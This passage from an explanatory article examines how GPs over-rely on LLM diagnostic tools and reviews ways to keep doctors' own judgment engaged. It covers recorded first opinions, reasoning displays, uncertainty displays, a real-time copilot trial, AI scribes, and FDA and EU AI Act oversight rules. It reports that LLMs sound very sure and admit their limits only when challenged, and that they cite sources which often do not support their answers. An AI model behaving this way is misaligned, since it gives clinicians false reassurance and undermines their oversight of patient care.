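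A GP can commit to an initial view with less effort by typing "?IBS ?coeliac ?cancer" before opening the tool, but the model may then read the list and repeat it. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, yet its lists still overlapped heavily with the physicians' lists. Software could prevent this by recording the doctor's list but withholding it from the model until the model has produced its own. That would keep both opinions independent, although the heart-sound experiment suggests that some doctors would still abandon theirs.

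### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Forcing gives doctors an opinion to compare with the tool's, but they still have to work out which is right. Developers have tried to help by displaying the tool's reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. Checking an explanation of an open-ended diagnosis such as IBS will often take at least as much effort as making the diagnosis.

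The form of the explanation also seems to matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press article, describes a 2026 study in which Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists advice from an LLM. The radiologists were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow its incorrect suggestions when it presented a differential diagnosis, which is surprising because a list of alternatives might be expected to make doctors more cautious. One possible reason is that a wrong step in a chain of reasoning is easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis in a list where every entry looks plausible.

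A tool could also list the findings that count against its leading diagnosis. For the woman, the list might include her age, since new bowel symptoms at 57 are unusual for IBS. Physicians in the CORA experiment had no such list. They saw sources the LLM had cited for its answer, and Chanda and colleagues report that physicians judged only 60.6% of those sources to support it. The nearest test with clinicians is again the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the model listed where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticised both views. Physicians scored higher when they used the model, but it also gave them its own diagnoses and next steps, so the trial can't show what the criticism contributed.

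LLMs do not reliably indicate uncertainty unprompted. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee GPs in Germany, most of whom felt that LLMs made them less uncertain, mainly by confirming what they already thought. Some had noticed that a model could sound very sure and state its limits only when they challenged it. One described "a false sense of security" when the model's answer matched their own idea. A tool that showed its uncertainty without being asked might prevent some of this false reassurance.

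There is little evidence that displaying an AI's uncertainty helps. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, along with a message giving its confidence whenever that was low. They did not do significantly better than participants who saw only an explanation. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* tested an uncertainty display with nine physicians, who reviewed software-drawn outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. They rated their trust in the outlines at 3.8 out of 5 with the display and 3.2 without it, and took 38.6 seconds per review instead of 45.2.

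Those results would be welcome if the display directed physicians to the parts of the outline most likely to be wrong, but worrying if it only reassured them. Ratings of trust and speed can't show which happened, because a physician could gain both by checking less. During a visit, a GP who sees an LLM's 70% confidence rating for IBS still has to decide which question to ask next.

### Prompting the next question

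Suggesting that question is the most direct remedy for a search that ends too early. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a tool that does this while the doctor is talking to the patient. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by an LLM. The patients answered only what they were asked, so a physician who didn't ask about a symptom might never hear of it.

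In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, the tool listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with short reasons, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Physicians submitted up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation. After statistical adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. That is one more correct diagnosis submitted for every eight consultations with the tool, although the confidence interval runs from four to 37 consultations.

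This outcome is useful for studying narrowed attention because it measures whether physicians were still considering the right disease when the visit ended. The physicians also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often with the tool (57% compared with 47.8%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers measured the effect of wrong advice unusually well by also running the tool in the background of the unassisted consultations, where physicians could not see its suggestions. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for physicians who had not seen it. Physicians can make the same error without seeing the suggestion because a misleading case can fool a doctor and an LLM in the same way. Without the hidden comparison, a study might have attributed the full 55.8% to the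 tool, when its apparent effect was 17 percentage points. Even that effect is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.89 to 5.19, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

Consultations took 10.7% longer with the tool, which would add about a minute to a 10-minute appointment if the increase were the same in practice. An extra minute seems reasonable for this gain in accuracy, but ordinary patients would probably benefit less, because the researchers chose difficult cases and physicians without the tool could not look anything up. The researchers' listed affiliations also include the tool's manufacturer, Medsys AI.

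The published results do not show whether the physicians asked more questions or just picked diagnoses from the list. Cusacovich and colleagues have transcripts of the conversations, so they could count how often a physician asked a question soon after the tool suggested it.

A simpler tool could name only the most dangerous alternative and the quickest way to check for it. When the GP types "?IBS" for a 57-year-old, the tool might display "Bowel cancer? Ask about bleeding and weight loss." The GP could read this in a few seconds and ask both questions in under a minute. No trial with clinicians seems to have tested such a prompt separately from a longer list or a full set of advice. As with other alerts, its designers would have to choose a threshold for showing it.

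### Whether AI scribes give time back to the visit

All of this checking would be easier if the GP had more time. AI scribes might free up some by doing most of the typing.

AI scribes have saved physicians a small amount of time in randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA Health, a Californian hospital and clinic group, to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Physicians using Nabla cut the time they spent in each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, or about half a minute for a note that normally takes five minutes. Those using Microsoft's DAX did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

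That half-minute is time spent on the note, not with the patient. A physician who writes notes in the evening will finish work sooner, but the woman's appointment won't be any longer. If he types during the visit, he could use the time to ask her about weight loss or to start the next appointment on time. Record software can measure how long a note was open, but not what the physician did with the time he saved. To find out, researchers would have to record visits with and without a scribe and count the questions, examinations and minutes of conversation.

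A scribe may still improve attention without saving time, because a doctor who isn't typing can notice when a patient pauses before answering. The doctor also has to check the draft, and physicians in the UCLA trial reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes. If a diagnostic tool then uses an uncorrected draft, the mistake becomes part of the tool's input.

### What regulators require

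In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some diagnostic software as a medical device. The law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

In its 2022 guidance on decision support, the FDA considered automation bias, or relying too much on software, more likely when the software gives a single answer rather than a list and when clinicians have to act urgently. Since revising the guidance in January 2026, the agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions still falls outside the exemption, because a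 clinician in an emergency may have no time to review its reasoning.

A routine GP appointment is not time-critical in this sense, since the woman's bowel symptoms can wait until tomorrow. But her GP may have only six minutes for them, which in practice may leave him no more able to review the software's reasoning than a doctor in an emergency. The exemption depends on whether he could check the basis for the software's advice, not on whether he does. The study of radiologists also casts some doubt on the assumption that a list is safer than a single answer, although one study of image reading can't settle the question for general practice.

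Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Medical software generally counts as high-risk under the Act if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software.

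An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers will have to decide how to meet Article 14, which does not prescribe a traffic light, a recorded first diagnosis or any other method. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since the physicians in the first Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite having completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course.
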